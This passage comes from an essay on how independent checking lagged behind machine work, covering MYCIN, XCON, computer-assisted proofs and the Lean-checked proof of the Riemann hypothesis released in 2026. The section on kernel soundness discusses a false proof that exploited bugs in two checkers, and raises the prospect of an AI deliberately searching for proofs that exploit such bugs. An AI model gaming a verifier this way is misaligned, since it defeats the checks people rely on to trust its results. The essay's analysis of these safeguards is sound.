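MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, a difference far too small to show that MYCIN was better. The study does show that MYCIN was in the same range as the specialists and well ahead of the student. In the three cases that MYCIN lost, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted two drugs. These could be three separate disagreements or a single one about how cautious to be.

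### What agreement among experts was worth

The researchers knew which organism the laboratory had eventually identified in each patient, which was the closest the study came to ground truth. MYCIN's treatment would have worked against that organism in all ten cases. But a program that fails with one patient in four would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten, so this test alone could not rule out a serious weakness.

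Checking prescriptions against the laboratory result also rewards doctors who prescribe more drugs than the patient needs. The doctors at the county hospital covered every organism too, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A good prescription covers the likely organisms without exposing the patient to needless side effects, and the laboratory result can't show whether a prescription strikes that balance.

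The patient's recovery is no better as a standard. *The Problem of Evaluation* points out that patients can die after the best available treatment and recover after the wrong one. The original advice may still have been sensible if the organism turns out to be one so rare that no specialist would have considered it. The team therefore compared MYCIN's advice with the experts' opinions and counted agreement as success, even if the shared view later proved wrong.

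Such agreement is good evidence that a doctor who consulted MYCIN would get roughly the advice a specialist would have given, which would be valuable in a hospital without specialists. As with the ECG programs that researchers graded against cardiologists, the agreement is much weaker evidence that the advice was right, because MYCIN's rules and the judges' training came from similar sources. Using judges from other cities removed the effect of local habits, but the test still could not detect errors shared by the profession.

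The judges often disagreed with each other. *The Problem of Evaluation* includes a later analysis by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student, who found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. The judges approved a little over half of the prescriptions, so two people approving that share at random would have agreed about 50% of the time. Some judges also contradicted themselves. They rejected treatments identical to their own 15 times, and rated identical treatments for the same patient differently 22 times. Letsinger suspected that they were reacting to differences in dose, which they had been instructed to ignore.

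The team had wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's treatment in at least 90% of cases before any hospital used it. With judges like these, that target looks unrealistic, since none of the Stanford specialists won majority approval in more than five cases in ten. The cases were unusually hard, and experts would have agreed more on routine ones, but the team had set its target by guessing how much experts agree.

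Letsinger also scored the eight judges by treating their own recommendations as prescriptions for the others to rate. The judges averaged 69.9%, and half of them scored higher than any of the ten original prescribers. This counts against the popular idea that MYCIN outperformed the best human experts. However, the judges had the advantage of seeing all ten prescriptions before writing their own.

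### Why hospitals did not use MYCIN

*eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* attributes MYCIN's failure to enter practice to the time it took to type in the data, the lack of personal computers, and ethical concerns. All three are plausible. A busy doctor would have had to find a terminal and type in facts already in the patient's paper chart. The test had avoided this problem because the researchers entered the data themselves.

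Yu and colleagues had left several questions open, including whether practising doctors would accept the program, what it would cost, who would be legally responsible, and whether it would help patients. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps in the life of an expert system. The fourth is a formal test of accuracy, and the fifth is to find out whether the intended users will accept the system. Hardly any expert system had reached the fifth step. MYCIN had no verification lag, because its developers checked it before anyone relied on it and it was never widely relied on.

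### Configuring a computer

Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Customers ordering a VAX-11/780, a computer the size of several cabinets, chose from about 420 components, and a typical order included around 90. Employees called technical editors worked out whether anything was missing and where each part should go, then drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. The company had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs.

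In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to try a rule-based program. He called it R1, but Digital called it XCON. Unlike MYCIN, XCON worked forward from the facts. Suppose it has placed a part called a unibus adaptor in a cabinet and now has to give it a power supply. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) prints a general rule for putting an available power supply next to any such part. A more specific rule applies only to unibus adaptors and adds a voltage regulator. If both rules match, XCON uses the more specific one. If the order has no regulator, a third rule adds one. XCON took about 1,000 such steps to process an average order, and it never had to undo one except when packing circuit boards into boxes.

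The specialists could easily describe the usual procedure, but they had trouble listing the exceptions. By April 1979 McDermott had a prototype of XCON with about 250 rules that handled simple orders, and he guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. When he showed specialists its diagrams for harder orders, they would "look at me strangely" and ask how the program could have done that. The condition it had missed usually seemed obvious once someone explained it. Checking the program's output had become the main way to find out what the rules should be by September, when XCON had about 750 of them.

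### Fifty orders and a supervisor

Digital tested XCON in October and November 1979. It ran the 50 most recent orders through the program in groups of ten and had six experts examine the results. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, reports that the experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the other 48. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that the technical editors did not normally work out. McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected each mistake and ran the order again with the next group. The experts concluded that XCON was ready to replace human configurers.

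This was a less rigorous test than MYCIN's third. The experts knew whose work they were judging and had no human-drawn diagrams for comparison, so their belief that XCON would make fewer slips than a tired editor remained untested. But they had a firmer standard, because a part either fits in a slot or does not, and the technicians would eventually discover many of the mistakes the experts had missed.

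Fifty orders were also too few to exercise all the rules. In a separate set of 20 sample runs, McDermott found that about a third of XCON's rules were used in every order and another third in none. A rule needed in one order out of 100 has a 60% chance of not being used in any of 50 orders. Like the bad entries in the Pentium's table, a faulty rule that is rarely used could easily go undetected in a test of typical cases.

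When XCON entered regular use in January 1980, Digital made the technical editor for the VAX-11/780 the program's "supervisor", who checked every diagram, passed the correct ones to the technicians and reported the rest. The supervisor had previously done the whole configuration job by hand, and so could recognise a bad configuration without relying on the program. As XCON spread to Digital's other American plants, the company introduced a standard form for reporting problems.

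From May to December 1980, the supervisors filled in a form for about 40% of orders. The problems fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order data, and mistaken complaints. If each form described one problem, XCON's information was wrong or incomplete in about three-fifths of these cases, or 24% of all orders.

Many people at Digital were upset, because they had expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right soon after the validation. But the validation had found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24% if each mistake was in a different order. The exact match is luck, especially since orders had become more complex, but the validation had given a reasonable estimate of how XCON would perform on new orders. The results misled people only when they assumed that correcting those 12 mistakes had removed most of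 XCON's other errors.

Digital could use such an imperfect program because its mistakes were fairly easy to correct. An order could wait six to nine months before assembly, which left time to find a missing cable, and a wrongly placed circuit board could be moved. MYCIN's users would have been doctors who needed its advice because they had little experience of meningitis, so they could not have judged whether the advice was right. A wrong choice of antibiotic could kill the patient within days. These differences probably affected the two programs' fates more than their accuracy did.

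XCON's verification lag was close to zero. Digital tested the program before using it, and a qualified person then checked its output without relying on assurances from McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon. The supervisors surely missed some errors, but technicians then had to build a working computer from the diagrams, which gave them another chance to find mistakes.

### Keeping 6,200 rules up to date

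Once someone has corrected a table of logarithms, it stays correct, but XCON's rules described products that Digital kept changing. They also grew in number as people asked the program to do more:

| Date | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 |
| September 1979 | About 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | About 500 |
| December 1980 | About 850 |
| Mid-1980s | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

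The rewrite had fewer rules because McDermott and three colleagues found that many were unnecessary. About 100 tested whether XCON had finished a subtask, even though a subtask was finished whenever no other rule applied. McDermott had added rules one at a time as experts pointed out mistakes, which made the program harder to understand than necessary. XCON gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980. About 100 of them supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing, and the rest gave the program new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room.

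Digital had not expected maintaining XCON to require so much skill. Polit, who worked on AI at the company, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the group that took over the system were engineers without expertise in AI, and none knew the language its rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. Digital later set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people for such work. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

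Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year, or roughly 12 every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new language, RIME, that it hoped would make this easier. After so many changes, the 1979 validation was little evidence of how well the 1987 version worked. The supervisors' reports were more useful because they covered whatever version was running that day.

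A new rule can also introduce errors in cases the system used to get right. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases and running them again after every change. This is quick and catches many of these errors, but someone has to maintain the library too. If Digital replaced a cable with a longer one, the right diagram for an old order might change, and the program would fail the test even though it had just been corrected.

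McDermott worried that managers at Digital did not understand this. They thought of XCON as a program, which might one day be free of faults, while he thought of it as an expert, which would go on learning and making occasional mistakes. "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead," he wrote. He wondered whether a large company would be willing to give much responsibility to a program it knew was fallible.

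### Checking rules against each other

A set of 6,200 rules contains more than 19 million pairs that might conflict, too many to compare by hand. Researchers had already begun writing programs to find faults in sets of rules. In the 1970s Randall Davis, who worked on MYCIN, wrote one that compared each new rule with existing rules on the same subject. If most of those included a condition about how the bacteria had entered the body and the new rule did not, the program flagged a possible missing condition for the specialist to confirm. In the early 1980s the Stanford group built a more systematic checker for ONCOCIN, its program for advising on cancer treatment. The checker listed the possible combinations of conditions for a decision and looked for those with no rule or with conflicting rules.

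Three invented rules about the dose of a drug show how such a check works. The first gives a full dose to adults under 65 with healthy kidneys. The second gives a half dose to anyone with impaired kidneys, and the third gives a quarter dose to children. Filling in every combination produces this table:

| Patient | Healthy kidneys | Impaired kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Quarter dose | Quarter dose or half dose |
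| Adult under 65 | Full dose | Half dose |
| Adult 65 or over | No rule | Half dose |

A computer can find the gap and the contradiction without any medical knowledge. It doesn't need correct answers to compare against, and it can find faults in rare combinations of conditions that would not come up in 50 test cases. But a table with 20 yes-or-no conditions would have over a million entries, so a checker has to check small groups of related rules separately.

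Some apparent contradictions are also deliberate. XCON's general and specific rules for power supplies overlap, and MYCIN has certainty factors so that its rules can support conflicting conclusions. A checker can only report such cases and let a specialist decide whether they are faults.

Rules that pass every check of this kind can still be wrong. If the full dose in the example were ten times too high, the table would still pass. MYCIN's RULE145 gives a certainty factor of 1, meaning definite, to the conclusion that vancomycin is unsuitable for meningitis. Because of resistant bacteria, vancomycin has since become a standard part of the first treatment for suspected bacterial meningitis in the United States. The rule would not contradict any other rule in MYCIN, because the others are just as old.

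A set of rules can also pass a check for completeness and still ignore something important, because the checker can list combinations only of the facts that the programmers chose to include. The 1975 version of MYCIN used 65 kinds of facts about patients, cultures, organisms and drugs, and Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption" that these covered everything clinically relevant. A doctor can reason about an unfamiliar case from what is known about the body, but Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) note in *Expert Systems* that programs built on experts' stated knowledge mostly use "canned" tactics instead of first principles, so they have little to fall back on when a case does not fit.

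In July 1980 a manager at one of Digital's plants complained that XCON added necessary parts that were missing from orders. This had been one of the main reasons for building the program, but the plant's practice was to assemble whatever it could from the parts on the order and ask the customer about the rest. For the 20% of orders that were incomplete, XCON's diagrams therefore showed a computer that the plant was not going to build. McDermott and two colleagues at Digital changed the program to produce a second diagram for these orders, using only the parts that the plant could assemble without additions.

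## Mathematical proofs by computer

Unlike XCON's rules, a correct mathematical proof never goes out of date. Mathematicians have traditionally checked a new proof by reading it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that nobody could check this way, because it relied on about 1,200 hours of computer time.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie had raised the question in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England.

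### What the computer did and what people did by hand

The proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. If this map contained a country with only three neighbours, merging that country with one of them would give a smaller map, for which four colours must be enough. The restored country's neighbours would then use at most three colours, leaving a fourth free for it. The original map would therefore need only four colours, which contradicts the assumption. Mathematicians call a pattern *reducible* if an argument like this shows that the smallest map cannot contain it.

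The next step assigns each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. If three borders meet at every corner, which is the only case that needs proving, the charges add up to 12, however large the map. So at least one country has a positive charge, which means it has five neighbours or fewer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that all such countries were reducible, which would have proved the theorem. In 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that Kempe's argument failed for countries with five neighbours.

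Appel and Haken used 1,482 larger groups of countries in place of the country with five neighbours. They had to prove that each group was reducible, and that any smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one of them.

A computer did the first part. For each group, it tested whether every possible colouring of the surrounding ring of countries could be extended to the inside, if necessary after swapping two colours in part of the map. A ring of 11 countries has 7,381 essentially different colourings, and a ring of 14, the largest size they needed, has about 199,000. According to Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, they estimated that checking the output for one of the harder groups by hand would take someone about five years of 40-hour weeks.

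Appel and Haken did the second part by hand. They wrote 487 rules for moving charge between nearby countries. These moves leave the total at 12, so some country must still end up with a positive charge. They then checked about 10,000 possible surroundings of such a country and found a reducible group in each.

Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of this work and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the other 50 took five days. Haken was reassured that he and Appel could usually replace a faulty group with others, which he called "incredible stability". This was a reasonable argument, but it came from the people who had produced the proof.

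They sent the proof to their university's own journal, partly so they could suggest referees. Frank Allaire, a rival who had been close to his own proof, refereed the computer part. Jean Mayer refereed the hand-checked part, and Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going through it with him step by step. Both referees were experts, but a referee who works through a proof with its author may come to share the author's blind spots.

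### Doubts about the part without a computer

When Haken presented the proof of the four-color theorem in Toronto in 1976, many mathematicians said they were uneasy about its use of a computer, and some hoped the printouts contained an error. But most of the errors that people later found were in the part checked by hand. Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, verified about 40% of that part in the year he had for his master's thesis and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. Readers could follow the hand-checked part more easily than the programs, so they were more likely to find its errors.

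Robertson, Sanders and colleagues tried to verify the whole proof in the 1990s and gave up after a week. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever completely checked the hand-checked part independently. Someone who wanted to repeat the computer part would have had to write a program and type in 1,482 groups, which was laborious but possible. They decided that it would be easier to find their own proof, using the same general approach:

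| | Appel and Haken | Robertson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of countries | 1,482 | 633 |
| Rules for moving charge | 487 | 32 |
| Testing whether each group is reducible | By computer | By computer |
| Finding a group near every positive charge | By hand | By computer |

Thomas writes in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that others independently verified this second proof, including its programs. Verification therefore lagged by about 18 years, from the publication of the first proof in 1977 to the second in 1995. Appel and Haken's hand-checked argument may never have been independently checked in full.

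Some doubt remained because the second proof still depended on programs written specially for it. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that running the same code several times is weak evidence, because a programmer's mistake will give the same wrong result every time. In 2000 he proved that part of the code was correct. He could still have misstated what the code was supposed to do, so he decided to put the whole theorem into a form that a computer could check. He finished in 2005.

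### How a proof assistant works

Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. Most of the checking depends on a small part of the software, the *kernel*.

The kernel of one proof assistant, HOL Light, has ten rules of inference, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code. One simple inference goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". If the user has already proved that the square of every even number is even, and that 6 is even, the kernel will accept that 36 is even. If a script tries to derive that 49 is even in the same way, the kernel will reject the step because there is no theorem that 7 is even. The rest of the software can search for a proof by any method, including guesswork, but only the kernel can turn a statement into a theorem.

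Gonthier used an assistant called Coq, which works on a similar principle to Lean. These systems treat a proof of "if A then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. They check a proof by making sure that each function receives the right kind of input, much as some programming languages do not allow adding a number to a word. They produce a complete record of the proof that a different program can check again.

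Spelling out every step of the four-colour theorem's proof would have been impractical, since a single group with a ring of 14 countries can involve about 20 million cases. Gonthier instead proved once that his testing program never classifies a group as reducible when it isn't. Coq then only had to run the program on each of the 633 groups.

The formal proof has about 60,000 lines. In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier explains that to be sure it proves the right theorem, a reader needs to understand only about 230 of them, which define real numbers, maps and colourings. Coq checks the rest. A human referee gets tired and may trust a famous author's claim that a step is obvious, but Coq's kernel applies the same rules to every line. If the kernel is sound, the proof's length and author don't affect the reliability of the check.

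### Packing spheres

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of stacked oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998 with a long text and three large sets of computer calculations. The referees found every specific claim they checked in detail essentially correct, and reported a "strong degree of conviction" about the approach. But they could not check everything, and the full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

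Hales had already announced a project to produce a formal proof in 2003. The hardest part was a set of several hundred inequalities, each of which had to hold for every value of up to six variables. Testing individual values would leave gaps between them, so the project calculated with whole intervals. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, illustrate this with the function x − arctan x. Suppose one wants to prove that it is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over this range, arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the function lies between 1 − 1.11 = −0.11 and 2 − 0.78 = 1.22. This doesn't settle the question, but cutting the interval in half does:

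| Range of x | arctan x is at most | x − arctan x is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.11 | 0.39 |

The project used a more efficient version of this method but still had to divide the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces. Proving these took about 5,000 processor-hours in July and August 2014. HOL Light did the arithmetic with whole numbers and proved each result as a theorem, so a faulty division circuit like the Pentium's would not have affected it. A second run on different computers that October gave identical results.

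While formalizing the proof, Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors, as well as a more serious one in the hardest part of the original text. They also found a bug in one of the original programs. The bug had not affected the 1998 result, but it made them miss two cases in an early draft of the new version. Because they had revised the proof to make it easier to formalize, they could not say that the original text and programs were free of errors. The verification lag for the theorem was 16 years, and closing it took about 20 years of human labour, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

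### Proof as a social process

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that formal checking could not replace ordinary mathematical discussion. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues discuss its proof, referees read it, and others simplify it, generalize it and use it. This process tends to expose errors in important proofs. De Millo and colleagues were mainly criticizing attempts to prove that computer programs were correct. They argued that such proofs would be so long and dull that nobody would want to read them, so the proofs would never go through this process and would not deserve the same confidence.

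*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* was right that mathematicians rely on each other to check proofs, but this process had also accepted Kempe's wrong proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years. It accepted another wrong proof, by Peter Guthrie Tait, from 1880 to 1891. The process also worked poorly for Appel and Haken's proof, which few people read in detail. In his 2009 blog post *The Four Color Theorem*, Lipton, who co-wrote *Social Processes*, still described their proof as impossible for a human to check and asked whether there was a proof that people could check.

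Gonthier's work suggests another reply, which is that nobody has to read all 60,000 lines of his proof because Coq, the compiler and the processor are general tools that many other people use and test. He thinks these tools get more testing than the mind of any one mathematician reviewing a manuscript. Confidence in a formal proof therefore still depends partly on a community, but the community examines the checker instead of each proof. Chip designers have benefited from this approach since the 1990s.

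Writing a formal proof can also improve understanding. To make Coq accept every detail, Gonthier had to find simpler ways to describe maps, and he discovered what he believed was a new definition of when a map can lie flat. But this happened because a person had to write the proof, and it need not happen when an AI writes one.

More problems with ordinary written proofs emerged in autumn 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, a sign error had led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had any Lean code. In November a mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, and readers using AI reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Another proof of the hypothesis, which nobody had read,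 appeared at almost the same time.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and encodes information about the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. If true, it would put the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

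On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. No paper accompanied it, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of nearly 300,000 proved theorems. The communities followed four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on November 12 in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

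The first criterion was that the formal statement had to express the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained such a statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined. A mathlib contributor had added it years earlier, "just for fun", according to mathlib's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. No one had a proof at the time, so the statement could not have been written to fit one.

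Second, the code had to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all got the same exported record of the proof. Third, the final theorem had to be the one stated in Mathlib, since code can redefine familiar words. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The fourth criterion was that the proof had to be valid. Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's official kernel and others written by different people in different programming languages. They worked from the exported record, so malicious instructions in the original files could not have interfered.

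In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check that he ran at the University of Waterloo on five theorems, including a more general hypothesis about related functions. Besides compiling the files, he listed every axiom the theorems depended on. This matters because a Lean user can declare the Riemann hypothesis to be an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms. The official kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and an independent checker called nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depended on.

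Rubinstein used Claude Code, an AI tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. The kernels checked whether the proof was correct; relying on Claude for that would have been a serious weakness. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that others could repeat the work, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran his own checks.

On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It is not much longer than Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, though it also draws on Mathlib's 2.5 million lines. Rubinstein's check finished the next day. The five statements were identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted the proof after five hours.

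The verification lag was about one day for both the full proof and the short version. This was possible only because people had prepared for years, so the statement, the library and the checkers all existed before the proof did, much as Maskelyne's comparer had the difference test ready before the tables arrived.

### Does the statement mean what people think it means?

People still have to compare the formal statement with the theorem they had in mind. Buzzard gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would eventually discover this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement. A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

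A formal proof sometimes covers less than its readers assume. Buzzard considers 290 theorems with Lean code and counts about 38 OpenAI papers among them whose code does not even state the main theorem. One paper concerns a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed it did.

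The amount people need to read varies enormously. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's carefully examined definitions were enough. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to state that theorem take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is fairly good evidence, because a wrong definition of one of the groups would usually make the classification false, but it cannot rule out every mistake.

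### Is the kernel sound?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel and the checker nanoda both accepted the disproof.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The official kernel did not check part of one kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the official kernel's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part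 of the design, much as publishers of logarithms had copied Vlacq's errors.

Two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely fail on the same proof by accident. But this protection is much weaker if someone, or an AI, looks for a proof that exploits both bugs. So it matters who wrote a formal proof if the kernel may have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs without being told to.

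In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that independent checkers were worth the trouble, and knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker is therefore useful if people keep it up to date and its author did not copy the first.

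The developers also began to prove the checkers correct. One checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, as long as the version of set theory used in that proof is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. De Moura warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the compiler could still introduce an error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same method. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof, so anyone who disputes the result would have to explain how all these checkers failed on the same proof.

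### Does anyone understand it?

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Ian Stewart complained that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

Rubinstein has started a guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. In the second draft, which is dated November 22 and has 265 pages, Rubinstein tries to present the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further assumptions. It does not fully prove any of these and relies on the Lean code for some of the material. A reader who follows the outline therefore still has to trust the software to confirm the theorem.

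This limits what mathematicians can do with the proof, though the theorem is no less certain. Someone who understands an argument can adapt it to another problem or notice that it proves more than its author claimed. The 76,000-line version suggests that AI may now do much of that work too. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes large-scale formalization but warns that formalizing everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage.

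## What the cases share and where they differ

In the eight cases, checking kept pace with some tasks and lagged decades behind others, sometimes within the same trade. Where tasks from one case had different lags, the table lists them in separate rows.

| Task | Why people delegated it | Check at the start | First adequate independent check | Lag | What prompted that check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
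| Nautical Almanac | Four hours' work for each longitude | Two computers, a comparer and differences | The same | About zero | Maskelyne was responsible for the result |
| Logarithm tables | Long multiplication was slow | Comparison with older tables | Sang's recalculation, 1870s, in part | Over 200 years to the last digit, less for surveyors | Sang distrusted the old tables |
| Office calculating machines | Many sums, costly clerks | Redoing sums, balancing totals | Proof totals and double punching, date uncertain | Zero to several decades | Probably bookkeeping habits |
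| Solving equations by computer | Millions of steps | Error theory and substitution | The same | About zero | Fear of rounding errors |
| Pentium division | Speed | Intel's own tests | Nicely's comparison of two chips, 1994 | About 1½ years | Odd results in research on primes |
| Horizon accounts | Thousands of branches | Cash counts against Horizon's own figure | High Court judgment, 2019 | About 19 years | A lawsuit by 555 claimants |
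| Parole prediction | Four people for 7,000 prisoners | Results for the men used to build the table | Hakeem's comparison, 1948 | About 15 years | Academic research |
| Credit scores, accepted customers | Too many applications | Monthly repayments | The same | About zero | Lenders' own losses |
| Credit scores, refused applicants | The same | None | Mostly none | Still open | Nothing yet |
| ECG reading | Cardiologists' time | A doctor's review | European test of 1,220 patients, 1991 | 13 to 20 years | A joint research project |
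| MYCIN | Few specialists in infections | Ratings by specialists | Blind test before any routine use | None | The developers' own research |
| XCON | Complicated orders, failed earlier programs | A supervisor read every diagram | The same | About zero | Digital had to build the machines |
| Four-colour theorem | Too many cases to test by hand | Two referees | A second proof, 1995 | About 18 years | A failed attempt to verify the first |
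| Kepler conjecture | Too many calculations to do by hand | Referees, incompletely | Formal proof, 2014 | About 16 years | The referees could not finish |
| Riemann hypothesis | Nobody had found a proof | Lean and several checkers | The same | About a day | Tools and criteria were ready |

Some of these dates are open to argument, but the almanac's is fairly certain. Maskelyne arrived at Greenwich in March 1765, and Royal Museums Greenwich reports that the data for 1767 were ready to print by the end of 1766, so the comparers had finished before any navigator relied on the data.

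A producer's private knowledge does not end a lag, so the table leaves out Intel's own discovery of the Pentium flaw in mid-1994 and the faults that Fujitsu's engineers had been logging for years. It also leaves out checks of systems other than the one people were using. Pipberger tested his ECG program against known diagnoses in 1975, but most hospitals bought other programs. Sanders's early test of parole scores used data on federal prisoners and did not test the Illinois table.

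The hardest omission to defend is the 2013 report on Horizon by Second Sight's accountants. Counting it would cut the lag from 19 years to 13. But the accountants never got all the documents they asked for, and the Post Office still insisted that Horizon was reliable when the case reached court. The date for the four-colour theorem has a different weakness, because the 1995 proof confirmed the theorem but not Appel and Haken's original argument.

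### Which tasks people handed over

One explanation is that machines took the tasks that people had already reduced to rules. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their model of production is

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}L_N^{\beta},$$

where $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine workers are added together, so one can fully replace the other. Nonroutine work multiplies the total, so it becomes more valuable as computers get cheaper. If $\beta$ is ½, four times as much routine input doubles the output from an extra hour of nonroutine work.

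American job data from 1960 to 1998 fit the model well. Routine work declined from the 1970s, and the shift was concentrated in industries that were computerizing rapidly. The shift had been small in the 1960s, before most of these industries had computers. But part of the claim is true by definition, since a task counts as routine only if a machine can do it.

In the eight cases, the rules seldom existed in advance. Prony's mathematicians had to break logarithms down into additions, Burgess had to turn a prisoner's file into 21 factors, and McDermott discovered many of XCON's rules only when specialists objected to its diagrams. Even where rules did exist, machines could take a very long time to arrive. Daston describes the first day of Edwin Dunkin, who became a computer at the Greenwich observatory in 1838, aged seventeen. He started at eight in the morning with a book of printed forms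 for calculating the position of Mercury and "very little instruction", and by eight that evening older colleagues had complimented him. Rules had made the work simple enough for a boy ninety years before the almanac office rented its punched-card machines. Nor did having rules ensure that a machine would be used, since MYCIN had almost 500 and no hospital used it routinely.

Machines no longer need written rules to take over a task. Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of nonroutine tasks, and machines now do both. Nobody could have written down rules for finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Catalini and colleagues therefore propose that whether a machine can take over a task now depends on whether the task can be measured. This fits mathematics, where Lean shows at once whether a step is valid, and parole, where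 officials could count violations. It fits ECGs less well, because hospitals bought the programs long before anyone had a shared measure of how often the programs were right.

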